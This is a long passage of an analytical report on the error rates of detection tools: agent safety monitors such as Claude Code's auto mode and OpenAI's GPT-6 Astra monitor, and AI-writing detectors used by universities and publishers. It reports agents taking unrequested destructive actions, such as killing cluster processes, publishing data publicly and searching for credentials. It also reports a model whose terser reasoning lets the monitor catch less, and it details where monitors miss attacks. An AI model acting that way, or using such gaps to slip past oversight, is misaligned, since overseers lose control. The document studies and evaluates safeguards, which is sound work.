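With a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83%, the monitor is correct in most of its blocks only if dangerous calls make up more than about 1 in 200 of the calls it checks. If 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 calls include 10 dangerous ones. The monitor blocks about 8 of these and 40 harmless calls, so 17% of its blocks are correct.

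In its August account, Anthropic cites blocks in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto as evidence that the monitor is useful, but the figure could be the same even if Gusto's agents never attempted anything dangerous. If each harmless call has a 0.4% chance of being blocked and errors are independent, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

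### A stress test on ambiguous tasks

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which objects the agent could touch, how many, or how risky the setting was. BestHub's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists four kinds of task: deleting branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing leftover files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The language model Claude Opus judged whether each one was safe, and people checked its work.

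BestHub gives the overall counts. Combined with the rates that Ji and colleagues report, they imply the following breakdown.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Monitor allowed | 64 | 47 |
| File edit, skipped the monitor | 51 | 42 |
| **Total** | 142 | 111 |

Auto mode as a whole let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, or 81%. Many of these were file edits inside the project, which the monitor never checks. Of the 91 unsafe actions it checked, the monitor missed 64, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked, a false positive rate of 32%.

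On these tasks, a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. The monitor blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it saw and 32% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. The sample is small, so the true ratio could be somewhat above or below 1, but it is far below the roughly 200 that Anthropic's figures imply for ordinary work.

The monitor's decisions seem to have depended more on how dangerous an action was than on whether the user had allowed it. According to BestHub, auto mode blocked 9% of safe actions in low-risk settings and 35% in high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's own finding that most misses happen when the monitor correctly identifies a command as dangerous but wrongly classifies it as approved by the user.

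### Why the two sets of figures differ

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in workload, which probably explains most of it. Most real tool calls are plainly harmless, while every prompt in the stress test was a borderline case. The two false positive rates are compatible. If 1 in 80 of Anthropic's harmless calls had been as ambiguous as those in the stress test, a 32% error rate on those calls alone would have produced the overall rate of 0.4%.

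The tests also cover different parts of the system. The 81% includes unsafe file edits that Anthropic does not send to the monitor because users can review them later, but in the stress test some of these edits had the same effect as a dangerous command. This gap probably remains, since *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an October comparison of approval systems, notes that file operations Claude Code already allows inside the working folder still skip the monitor. That study also ran auto mode's rules on a different company's model, so its results would not show the error rates of Anthropic's own version.

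A third difference is how the actions were labeled. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. In the stress test, a language model applied a definition of permission to cases chosen because permission was unclear. A different judge might have labeled some actions differently, which would have changed the error rates.

Anthropic has also changed the monitor since March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the ones the monitor missed with Anthropic. After the changes, the miss rate across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

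The August account gives no new false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the improvement raised that rate. Much of the change was to give the monitor more facts, such as whether a repository is public, which can reduce both false positives and missed detections. But only a new test on harmless actions would show whether false positives fell.

Another test in the August account provides little evidence of how well the monitor works, because the Claude models tested resisted almost every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, hid malicious instructions in material that agents read while working. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but with no monitor, only 0.09% succeeded on average, or fewer than one in 720.

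### Harm in production sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database.

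Harm at that level or above, which the user had not explicitly asked for, occurred in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. Anthropic found this gap at every severity it examined.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode. If, for example, it flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would have the higher overall rate. The pipeline may instead have flagged fewer auto mode sessions than manual ones, in which case auto mode's advantage would be larger than it looks.

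Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and people who follow that advice will have more opportunities for serious harm in their manual sessions. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't separate the effect of the monitor from the kind of work people gave it. It also doesn't measure false positives. (A later section covers a controlled experiment with 1,053 testers, which avoids the problem of users choosing their mode.)

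### OpenAI's internal monitor

OpenAI has a separate monitor that reviews its employees' sessions with coding agents after the fact. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff for review. Many of these alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which is meant for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

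If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million trajectories, 1,000 alerts put the false positive rate at the moderate level at no more than about 1 in 10,000, even if every alert was false. There were no alerts at the highest level, so the rule of three gives an upper bound there of about 3 in 10 million, provided that errors are independent.

The bound is weakened by a mismatch in units, since alerts are counted by conversation and the total is counted by trajectory. If the average conversation contained several trajectories, the rate per conversation would be higher. The bound also doesn't show what share of the 1,000 alerts were correct. For a company, 1,000 alerts over five months would mean reviewing about seven a day, which is manageable even if most of them are false.

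The same figures are almost no help in estimating how often the monitor misses misbehaviour. It raised no alerts at the highest level, which could mean that no agent schemed or that some did and the monitor caught none of them. The alerts from staff tests show that the monitor can catch some staged misbehaviour, but recall can't be calculated without the number of tests it missed.

OpenAI compared the monitor's flags with reports that employees made through other channels. The monitor had flagged every interaction they reported, as well as incidents they had not reported. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the number of reports. If there were 50, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 6%. That estimate would also cover only misbehaviour obvious enough for employees to notice, whereas the monitor matters most for the cases they don't notice.

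### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra outside the company

In September 2026 OpenAI extended this kind of monitoring to its customers. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it covers all tool-using work by GPT-6 Astra in external deployment. The monitor checks the agent's chain of thought, actions, inputs and outputs for signs that the agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes that the user did not request.

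When the monitor finds a potentially serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then read an explanation, inspect the agent's actions and decide whether to continue. Customers who use the model through a programming interface may be unable to resume a stopped conversation. OpenAI can't always explain a stop in detail, because it has promised some customers not to keep their data. A customer might therefore lose a session to a false flag without learning why.

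The system card's description of this monitor gives no false positive rate or precision. It calls the thresholds "conservative". OpenAI used the same word for the monitor on its long-running model and later tuned that monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so the word probably means that the monitor stops sessions readily.

The card comes closest to giving a precision figure for severity 4, the highest level, which applies when an action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says that only false positives and synthetic tests have ever triggered this level, so every flag in real use has been wrong so far, a precision of zero. This is to be expected when a tool searches for something extremely rare, and the flags can still be useful because there appear to be very few of them.

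According to the card, the monitor also assigns a priority to each problem it finds, and the highest priority triggers an immediate alert to the security team. OpenAI expects the precision of these assignments to improve but does not report their current precision.

The card's main measure of monitors is the g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of innocent items that the monitor leaves unflagged. Like accuracy, it can be the same for monitors with very different false positive rates. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as does one with 81% recall and no false positives. On a million harmless sessions, the first would produce 100,000 false flags and the second none.

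The bound from OpenAI's internal monitor doesn't apply to customers either. OpenAI's employees work mostly on its own code, under rules the company can describe to the monitor. Customers have their own rules and systems, and the monitor often can't know what each customer permits. If the false positive rate for customers were 1 in 10,000 sessions, a million harmless sessions a day would result in about 100 wrongful interruptions, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would result in about 1,000.

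### Harmless requests about harmful topics

A monitor can score very well in a test and still fail on harmless cases that resemble harmful ones. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) show this in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise when an agent was about to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The probe detects misuse by the user, but the problem applies equally to monitors for misbehaviour by the agent.

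The harmless examples were copies of the harmful requests with neutral wording in place of both the topic and the requested action. The probe separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 to 0.99 in the six models tested.

At its original threshold, the probe flagged between 91% and 100% of harmless test requests written on the same topics, which asked for protective, educational or fact-checking help. It had apparently learned to recognise dangerous subjects, because its training examples did not require it to distinguish requests to do harm from requests to prevent it.

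Adding these hard negatives to the training data largely solved the problem. With the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate, the retrained probe caught at least 98.7% of the harmful cases. A simple classifier using only the request text caught at least 98.4%, so the examples mattered far more than access to the model's internals.

This is still an easy test. A language model wrote the harmless requests following fixed templates, and Nawal and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model. Real users phrase things in many more ways. Still, the result gives buyers a reason to ask how many of the harmless cases in any monitor's test looked dangerous. The safe actions in the stress test of auto mode did look dangerous, and the monitor wrongly blocked about a third of those it checked.

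### What happens when a monitor looks harder

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but only one contained misbehaviour, so a monitor could not succeed by reacting to the topic. The misbehaviour fell into three groups: breaches of safety rules or permissions, answers swayed by a misleading hint, and "specification gaming", where a model exploits a loophole to appear successful. To reduce disputes over labels, two experts had to agree on every case of gaming.

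Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation is only moderate, so some models were better than others on both rates.

The monitors' errors also depended on their instructions. When Yang and colleagues asked monitors to quote evidence of any misbehaviour, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but falsely flagged many more harmless responses. The researchers suggest that asking for evidence encourages a monitor to read too much into text that is easy to quote. Asking for quotes did little to help monitors detect answers swayed by a hint, where the signs are spread across the whole response.

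A small model trained as a monitor worked well only on the kind of misbehaviour in its training data. After training on insecure code, its miss rate on similar cases fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. When trained instead on answers swayed by a hint, the model missed little misbehaviour of any kind but flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category.

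Most of the benchmark consists of single answers, code samples and reasoning problems, and it mainly used older or cheaper models. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a current monitor would perform when following a long agent session. The training results are a reason for caution more generally, because a company can only train its monitor on misbehaviour it has already found or imagined.

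### Flag counts as a measure of alignment

OpenAI also uses its monitor to compare models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol complete the final turn of each. A language model simulated most of the tools, and the monitor graded the results.

| Severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
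| 3 or higher | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The drop from 73 to 34 is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI treats it as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning it more reliably does what its users and developers intend. The table also shows that the apparent rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on what counts as misbehaviour. The monitor flagged Astra in about one task in seven for minor problems, such as overstating success, and in about one in 1,600 for serious ones.

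If the monitor's error rates were the same for both models, false flags would hide part of the improvement. Suppose 20 of the serious flags for each model were false. Sol would then have 53 real cases and Astra 14, a fall of 74%, compared with a 53% fall in flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes this adjustment when the error rates are known.

But the error rates may differ between the two models. OpenAI judged misalignment in this test from the chain of thought, and the same system card reports that Astra writes shorter reasoning with less incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious cases but only 40% of Astra's, and made no false flags, Sol's 73 flags would represent about 91 real cases and Astra's 34 flags would represent 85. Nearly all of the improvement would disappear.

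Those recall figures are invented, and the real difference may be much smaller. Astra also behaved better in other tests in the card, including some that counted what the model did. But according to the card, a monitor with access to the full record generally detects a smaller share of what Astra does than of what Sol does, so a fall in flags is partly due to the monitor missing more.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed the tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the gap, but this check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

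The total can also hide changes in the kind of misbehaviour flagged. The overall count fell by half with Astra, and flags for deception and for sending data outside the company became less common, but flags for searching for credentials became more common. A company worried mainly about stolen passwords could therefore find the new model worse.

To compare the models fairly using flag counts, OpenAI would need the monitor's recall and false positive rate for each model. It could estimate recall by having both models carry out known misbehaviour in realistic sessions and measuring what share the monitor flags. To estimate the false positive rate at severity 3, people could review all 107 flagged tasks, which would take little work compared with the simulation.

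## What a false flag costs and who pays

The false positive rate measures how often a tool flags innocent items, but the harm depends mostly on what happens after a flag. When Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so the mistake adds one retry. If a university treats a false flag on an essay as proof, the student can lose a grade and be left with a disciplinary record.

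### Washington State University drops its detector

In February 2026, Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the vice provost to instructors, supports the decision with two figures. Turnitin analysed 148,547 pieces of student work in the autumn term of 2024, so a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 1,485 false flags. From 2023 to 2025, the hearing board found students "not responsible" in 33% of its AI cases because the detector result was the only evidence.

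The estimate of 1,485 applies the false positive rate to every paper, but only human-written papers can produce false positives. If AI wrote 20% of the papers, the estimate falls to about 1,190. The rate is a bigger source of uncertainty because it comes from Turnitin. At 2%, the top of the range Davis quotes, the same human-written papers would produce about 2,380 false flags.

These are also counts of flags, not accusations. Davis doesn't report how many flags led an instructor to act, or how many papers Turnitin flagged in total, so readers can't tell what share of the flags were false.

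A finding of "not responsible" does not mean that the student wrote the paper. WSU did not accept a detector result as the only evidence, so these cases failed no matter how likely the flag was to be correct. If 90% of the flags behind them were correct, 90% of the cleared students had used AI. The 33% measures how often instructors brought a case with too little evidence, not the detector's false positive rate. All of those students still went through a hearing that the university's own rules should have prevented.

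The WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* sets out faculty objections to the cancellation. The university had removed the tool mid-semester with almost no warning, apparently because the subscription was up for renewal. Faculty also asked how the university had measured the student distress that Davis described, and whether it was worse in some departments. The published response mentions student complaints but gives no figures.

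Some instructors had used a flag only as a reason to look further, such as by comparing an essay with the student's earlier writing. They pointed out that WSU was citing a use of the detector that it already prohibited. The objection is fair, but the prohibition had clearly not stopped instructors from filing cases based on a flag alone. WSU could have rejected cases without supporting evidence, which would have spared students those hearings and kept the tool for everyone else.

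Without a detector, instructors have to rely more on their own judgement, which also produces false positives. Davis cites a study in which even experts mistook at least 4% of human texts for AI writing, and concludes that suspicion is not enough for a finding either. The memo recommends redesigning assessments instead. That is harder in online and writing-heavy courses, where, as the WSU Faculty Senate post notes, instructors can't always replace essays with in-person exams.

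Davis names six other American research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. In Canada, the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives cost, unreliability and bias as reasons for switching it off. In Waterloo's tests, the detector more than once rated human text as 100% AI-generated. Waterloo also says that no product can effectively identify AI text. The tests of Pangram and GPTZero contradict this claim, but they did not include Turnitin.

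### What the Adelphi finding cost

The formal penalty in the Adelphi University case was light. The student had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days, or the university would stop him registering for courses. The mark on his record was more serious. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reports that his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion. The judge cleared his record almost 15 months after he handed in the essay. The ruling contains no finding that he had not used AI, although CBS News reports that the court made one.

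The student is autistic, and a tutor from a university support programme had helped him with the essay. Marber found that Adelphi had denied him an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promised, and had failed to consider the results from the other two detectors. The official who issued the finding against him also decided his appeal.

The professor had expected the integrity office to examine the evidence and decide for itself. He then learned that it had held the student responsible based on his report. Adelphi told the student that a group of faculty had reviewed the case. According to Newsday, Adelphi argued in court that Turnitin was reliable and that the professor had graded thousands of papers and had considered the essay's content as well as the score. But the whole case depended on the professor's report, which his email to the student had already weakened.

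Steptoe's *AI And Plagiarism In Higher Education* (2026), a law firm's guide for universities, contrasts this with *Yang v. Neprash*. The University of Minnesota had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. The professor relied on a change in writing style and on ideas the class had not covered, rather than on a detector. A federal court dismissed the student's lawsuit because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal.

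The two results suggest that a court will protect an accused student from an unfair procedure more readily than from a wrong conclusion. A university can follow its procedure correctly and still punish a student who wrote the work. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a lead to follow up with the student, which is how some of the WSU instructors used it.

### Writers who lose work

In November 2026 a British literary agent dropped a novelist whose first book, *Wild Horse Country*, had already sold in several countries. Schmidt reprints the agent's letter to colleagues in a Substack post. The agent had asked the novelist about AI before signing her, and had run portions of the book through two detectors, which rated them human-written. A publisher then ran the manuscript through Pangram, which indicated AI-generated text. The novelist produced 11 drafts and a notebook of character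 notes and plot plans. The agent ended the relationship the same day, suspended every deal in progress and promised to unwind those already agreed.

The author admits using Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting but denies that AI wrote any of the prose. According to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*, she says her drafts, handwritten notes and research show the work is hers.

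The public evidence does not settle who is right. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 1,000 excerpts from novels in Jabarian and Imas's test, so a false flag on a long piece of fiction is unlikely. The two clean results are weaker evidence, because they covered only parts of the book and some detectors miss much more AI text than others. But the letter does not give Pangram's score or the share of the book it flagged. Even at Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, publishers who screened 50,000 human-written manuscripts would wrongly flag about five.

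A correct flag can also lead to a false accusation if someone other than the author used AI. 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese account of a *WIRED* report, describes what happened to the horror novel *Shy Girl*. The publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition in March 2026 and stopped distributing the book in Britain. Pangram estimated that about 78% of the text was AI-generated. The author denies writing with AI and says that an editor used it to revise an earlier, self-published version, in which case a more accurate detector would not have helped her.

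Smaller losses are harder to trace to a flag. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter interviewed by Johnston, believes detector results lost her the job of writing a book proposal. The client confirmed screening her sample but said the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Fear of being flagged can burden writers in this way even if no detector ever flags them.

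### Why a person often cannot disprove a score

A plagiarism checker points to the source a student may have copied, so the student can compare the two texts and dispute the match. An AI detector has no source to show, so the accused person has to prove that they did not use AI on work usually written in private, months earlier.

Drafts are the obvious evidence that a person wrote a work, but AI can help write those too. *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing* (Friedman, 2026) describes writers who give an AI system their notes and an unfinished manuscript, then ask it to repair the plot or pacing. Such a writer would have plenty of genuine drafts. Drafts can even count against an author. Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding what it took as evidence of AI use in early versions of a novel longlisted for the Prix Goncourt, a major French literary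 prize.

An invented example shows how little producing drafts can help a flagged writer. Suppose a detector flags 100 writers, 90 of whom used AI. Suppose also that 9 of the 10 honest writers can produce convincing drafts, and so can 54 of the 90 who used AI. Of the 63 writers with drafts, 54 used AI, so producing drafts lowers the probability of AI use only from 90% to 86%. Of the 37 without drafts, 36 used AI, so failing to produce them raises the probability to 97%.

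Friedman concludes that writers gain nothing by making a special effort to keep such records. On these figures they would gain a little, mainly because an honest writer looks much worse without drafts. This kind of evidence therefore most disadvantages people who compose in their heads or revise a single file.

Several companies now sell software that records a writer's keystrokes and revisions. According to 凤凰网, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, says that a person can type out AI text word by word or use a program that imitates typing. He is right, though his company sells a competing kind of evidence. The software also misses work done outside it, such as voice notes.

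A clean result from another detector is weak evidence too, because people can try several and show only the results that clear them. Writers can sue, but Friedman notes that most can't afford to and that the other side could demand their private files. The person who chose the detector bears almost none of these burdens.

### When a monitor blocks an agent

False flags on agents usually do less harm than false flags on people, because an agent can try again immediately and has no reputation to lose. Anthropic designed auto mode to let the agent try again after a block, because even a 0.4% rate of wrong blocks would make long tasks impractical if each wrong block ended the session.

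Retrying after a false block takes little time only if the agent has another way to do the task. If auto mode blocks an unattended agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the process ends because no user is there to take over. An engineer who left the agent working overnight could find the job unfinished in the morning.

If the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and its errors were independent, it would block three given harmless calls in a row about once in 16 million times, and it would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 calls on average. But errors on one task are likely to have a common cause. If an error about what the user permitted makes the monitor block half of the agent's harmless calls, any three given harmless calls in a row have a one in eight chance of all being blocked, which would stop the work.

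Some blocks are also deliberately harder for users to get around. Anthropic has a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

When people review the flags, false ones mainly waste the reviewers' time. The hypothetical company with 10 million agent sessions had 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. At ten minutes per flag, the reviews would take about 1,680 hours, or 21 hours for each real case. That would be worthwhile for catching sabotage, but not for catching an exaggerated progress report.

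People who find a safeguard too disruptive may switch it off. Under Claude Code's older manual approval system, users approve 97% of the agent's requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the requests altogether or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Like false flags, most of these requests interrupt users unnecessarily, though they are not a monitor's errors. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because its engineers were starting to bypass the checks. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says that work across several code repositories used to stall while waiting for approval and now runs without interruption.

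A stricter monitor can therefore let more harm through. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions, auto mode's rate in one test, and a stricter version misses only 8.5% but annoys some users into switching it off. If 20% of users do so, and their agents attempt as many dangerous actions as anyone else's, the overall miss rate becomes

0.8 × 8.5% + 0.2 × 100% = 26.8%.

The stricter version is worse if more than about 9% of users abandon it. Students cannot switch off a university's detector, so the university can only learn from complaints and appeals when false flags do too much harm.

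### What misses cost

Nobody appeals against a miss, so the harm it does is easy to overlook. A student who submits AI work undetected gets a grade and perhaps a qualification without having learned the material. Other students are put at a disadvantage, and employers have less reason to trust the degree. At WSU, some of the students whose cases failed for lack of evidence had probably used AI, and in those cases the university's caution had the same effect as a miss.

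Publishers risk paying for a human-written book and receiving one written with AI. The agent for *Wild Horse Country* had a contract that banned AI beyond background research. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation quoted by Johnston, warns that authors can lose contracts because of false positives, and that the industry can lose readers' trust when detectors miss AI-written text.

The volume of AI submissions is a burden even when editors catch the AI text themselves. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021. By February 2023 that number had doubled, and the magazine temporarily stopped accepting work, which also shut out honest writers. Its editor, Neil Clarke, does not screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks they could help if editors check the results. He argues that editors who suspect a story is AI-written should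 reject it without accusing the writer. A magazine can reject a story without giving a reason, so a writer who is wrongly suspected loses one sale but suffers no harm to their reputation.

One harmful action by an agent that a monitor misses can do more harm than thousands of false flags. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public website. The attacks that Trajectory Labs tested included attempts at financial fraud and password theft, whose victims might never recover their losses.

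### Matching the response to the precision

An institution can't choose a response from the false positive rate alone. It needs the precision, which gives the number of false flags for each correct one:

false flags per correct flag = (1 − precision) / precision.

At 10% precision, there are nine false flags for each correct one. That ratio may be acceptable if a false flag causes one retry and a correct one saves a database, but not if each flag leads to a hearing.

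Claude Code offers some evidence of how many unnecessary requests users tolerate. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve an action, and many stop reading the requests or turn them off. They reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. Plans also come up less often and matter more, so precision is probably not the only reason for the extra care. Still, a safeguard that prompts users should probably be right far more than 3% of the time.

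Accusations need a much higher standard. Adelphi's code requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that guilt is more likely than not. If a university made 1,000 findings that each barely met this standard, almost 500 of the students could be innocent. To reach 99% precision when AI wrote 10% of the papers, a detector with 90% recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.1%. That rate is an average across students, and the rate for a student whose ordinary style sets off the detector can be far too high. An accusation should therefore also have evidence that does not come from a detector.

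The precision figures in the table are rough judgements, and a very costly miss would justify a lower one for everything except an accusation. (The next section turns costs into a threshold.)

| Response to a flag | Cost if the flag is false | Precision needed | False flags per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it for later analysis | Almost nothing, unless someone later uses it as evidence | 1% or less | 99 or more |
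| Block an action, with another way open | One retry | About 5% | 19 |
| Ask the user or the writer | A few minutes and some goodwill | About 10% | 9 |
| Delay until a person has checked | Hours of waiting and a reviewer's time | About 25% | 3 |
| Block with no way round | A lost job, sale or publication | About 90% | 1 for every 9 correct |
| Accuse a person | A penalty, a record and a damaged reputation | At least 99%, plus separate evidence | At most 1 for every 99 correct |

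## Choosing the threshold

The threshold that does the least harm depends on the prevalence and on how harmful a miss is compared with a false flag. An institution can calculate this threshold if it can estimate both. Otherwise it needs another rule, and the common rules can give very different thresholds for the same tool.

### The cost-minimising rule

Consider an item that has a probability *p* of being guilty. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false flag. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

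*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false flag / cost of a miss.

The left side is the odds that the item is guilty. By Bayes' rule, these are the starting odds, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the item's score. Dividing both sides by the starting odds gives the rule: flag the item when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π.

Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is guilty and a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false flag. The cut-off is then 999 / 50, or about 20. An item exactly at the cut-off has only a 2% chance of being guilty. Flagging 51 such items would produce about 50 false flags and prevent one miss, so the harm caused would equal the harm prevented. If the two errors were equally harmful, the cut-off would be 999, and the tool should flag only items that are more likely guilty than not.

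De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026) derive the same rule for blood tests in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*. They warn that the prevalence must be that of the population the test will be used on, not the share of sick people in the study. Here, someone who took the prevalence π from a test set in which half the cases were guilty would get a cut-off of 0.02 instead of 20, and would flag almost everything.

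### Reading the rule off the ROC curve

A buyer rarely knows the likelihood ratio of each score, but can measure recall and the false positive rate at several thresholds. Suppose a slightly lower threshold raises recall by Δ*R* and the false positive rate by Δ*F*. For each item checked, it prevents πΔ*R* misses and adds (1 − π)Δ*F* false flags, so the change pays as long as

Δ*R* / Δ*F* > (cost of a false flag / cost of a miss) × (1 − π) / π.

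The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which equals the likelihood ratio of the items that only the lower threshold flags. The curve normally starts steep and flattens towards the right, and the best threshold is where its slope falls to the cut-off. When guilty items are rare, the cut-off is usually high, so the best threshold is near the left end of the curve.

This slope differs from *R* / *F*, the likelihood ratio of a flag in the earlier calculations. *R* / *F* is an average over everything the tool flags, including the most obvious cases, so it can be high even when nearly all the items just above the threshold are innocent.

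### One stage or two in auto mode

According to the published error rates for Claude Code's auto mode, dropping the second stage would raise recall from 83% to 93.4% and the false positive rate from 0.4% to 8.5%. The slope is about 1.3 points of recall gained per point of false positive rate added.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the actions that the monitor checks is dangerous. Without the second stage, the monitor would catch 104 more of the 1,000 dangerous actions in a million, but it would also wrongly block about 81,000 more harmless ones. That is about 780 extra false blocks for each extra catch, so dropping the second stage is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous action does more harm than that many false blocks. The same calculation for the other options gives the ranges in the table.

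| Option | Recall | False positive rate | Cheapest if a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 0% | less than 5 false blocks |
| Both stages | 83% | 0.4% | 5 to 780 false blocks |
| First stage only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 780 to 14,000 false blocks |
| Block every action | 100% | 100% | more than 14,000 false blocks |

Using two stages does the least total harm over a wide range of assumptions about how harmful a miss is compared with a false block, but some misses are too harmful to fall within that range. If a false block causes only a 15-second delay for one retry, 780 of them add up to a little over three hours, and losing a production database could easily do more harm than that.

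That comparison makes the first stage alone look better than it is, because the rule gives every false block the same weight. With the first stage alone, an agent doing only harmless work would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks after about 235 calls on average, instead of about 5,000. Many users would probably switch off a monitor that interrupted them so often.

The estimate of 780 also rests on few examples. Anthropic measured recall on 52 dangerous actions, so the 10.4 points represent five or six actions that the first stage blocked and the second let through. The true gain could plausibly be from just under 4 points to 22, which puts the break-even between about 2,200 and 370 false blocks. On Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic data leaks, the gain was 3.9 points, for a break-even of about 2,100.

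The prevalence adds even more uncertainty, because 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. At a prevalence of 1 in 100, the break-even would be about 77 false blocks, and at 1 in 10,000 it would be about 7,800. More examples of dangerous actions would improve the estimate of recall but not of prevalence.

A small sample is no reason to put off the decision, according to Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*. They give the example of a traveller who has to take one of two buses to the station and should take the one that seems more likely to arrive on time, even if the difference is not statistically significant. The uncertainty matters for a separate decision, whether to collect more data. By this reasoning, Anthropic was right to choose a setting based on 52 examples and to plan a larger set.

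### When nobody agrees on the costs

A university can choose a threshold even if it never agrees on how many undetected AI essays are as bad as one false accusation. It can set a limit on the false positive rate, on the share of flags that are wrong, or on the number of flags.

Jabarian and Imas report Originality.ai's errors at five settings, so their data are useful for comparing these rules. The table applies the detector's results on text by Claude Opus 4 to 10,000 essays, including 200 (2%) by AI.

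| False positive rate | Recall | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 49% | 97 | 5 | 95% |
| 0.55% | 77% | 154 | 54 | 74% |
| 1.04% | 86% | 173 | 102 | 63% |
| 4.76% | 99% | 198 | 466 | 30% |
| 8.76% | 100% | 200 | 858 | 19% |

#### A cap on the false positive rate

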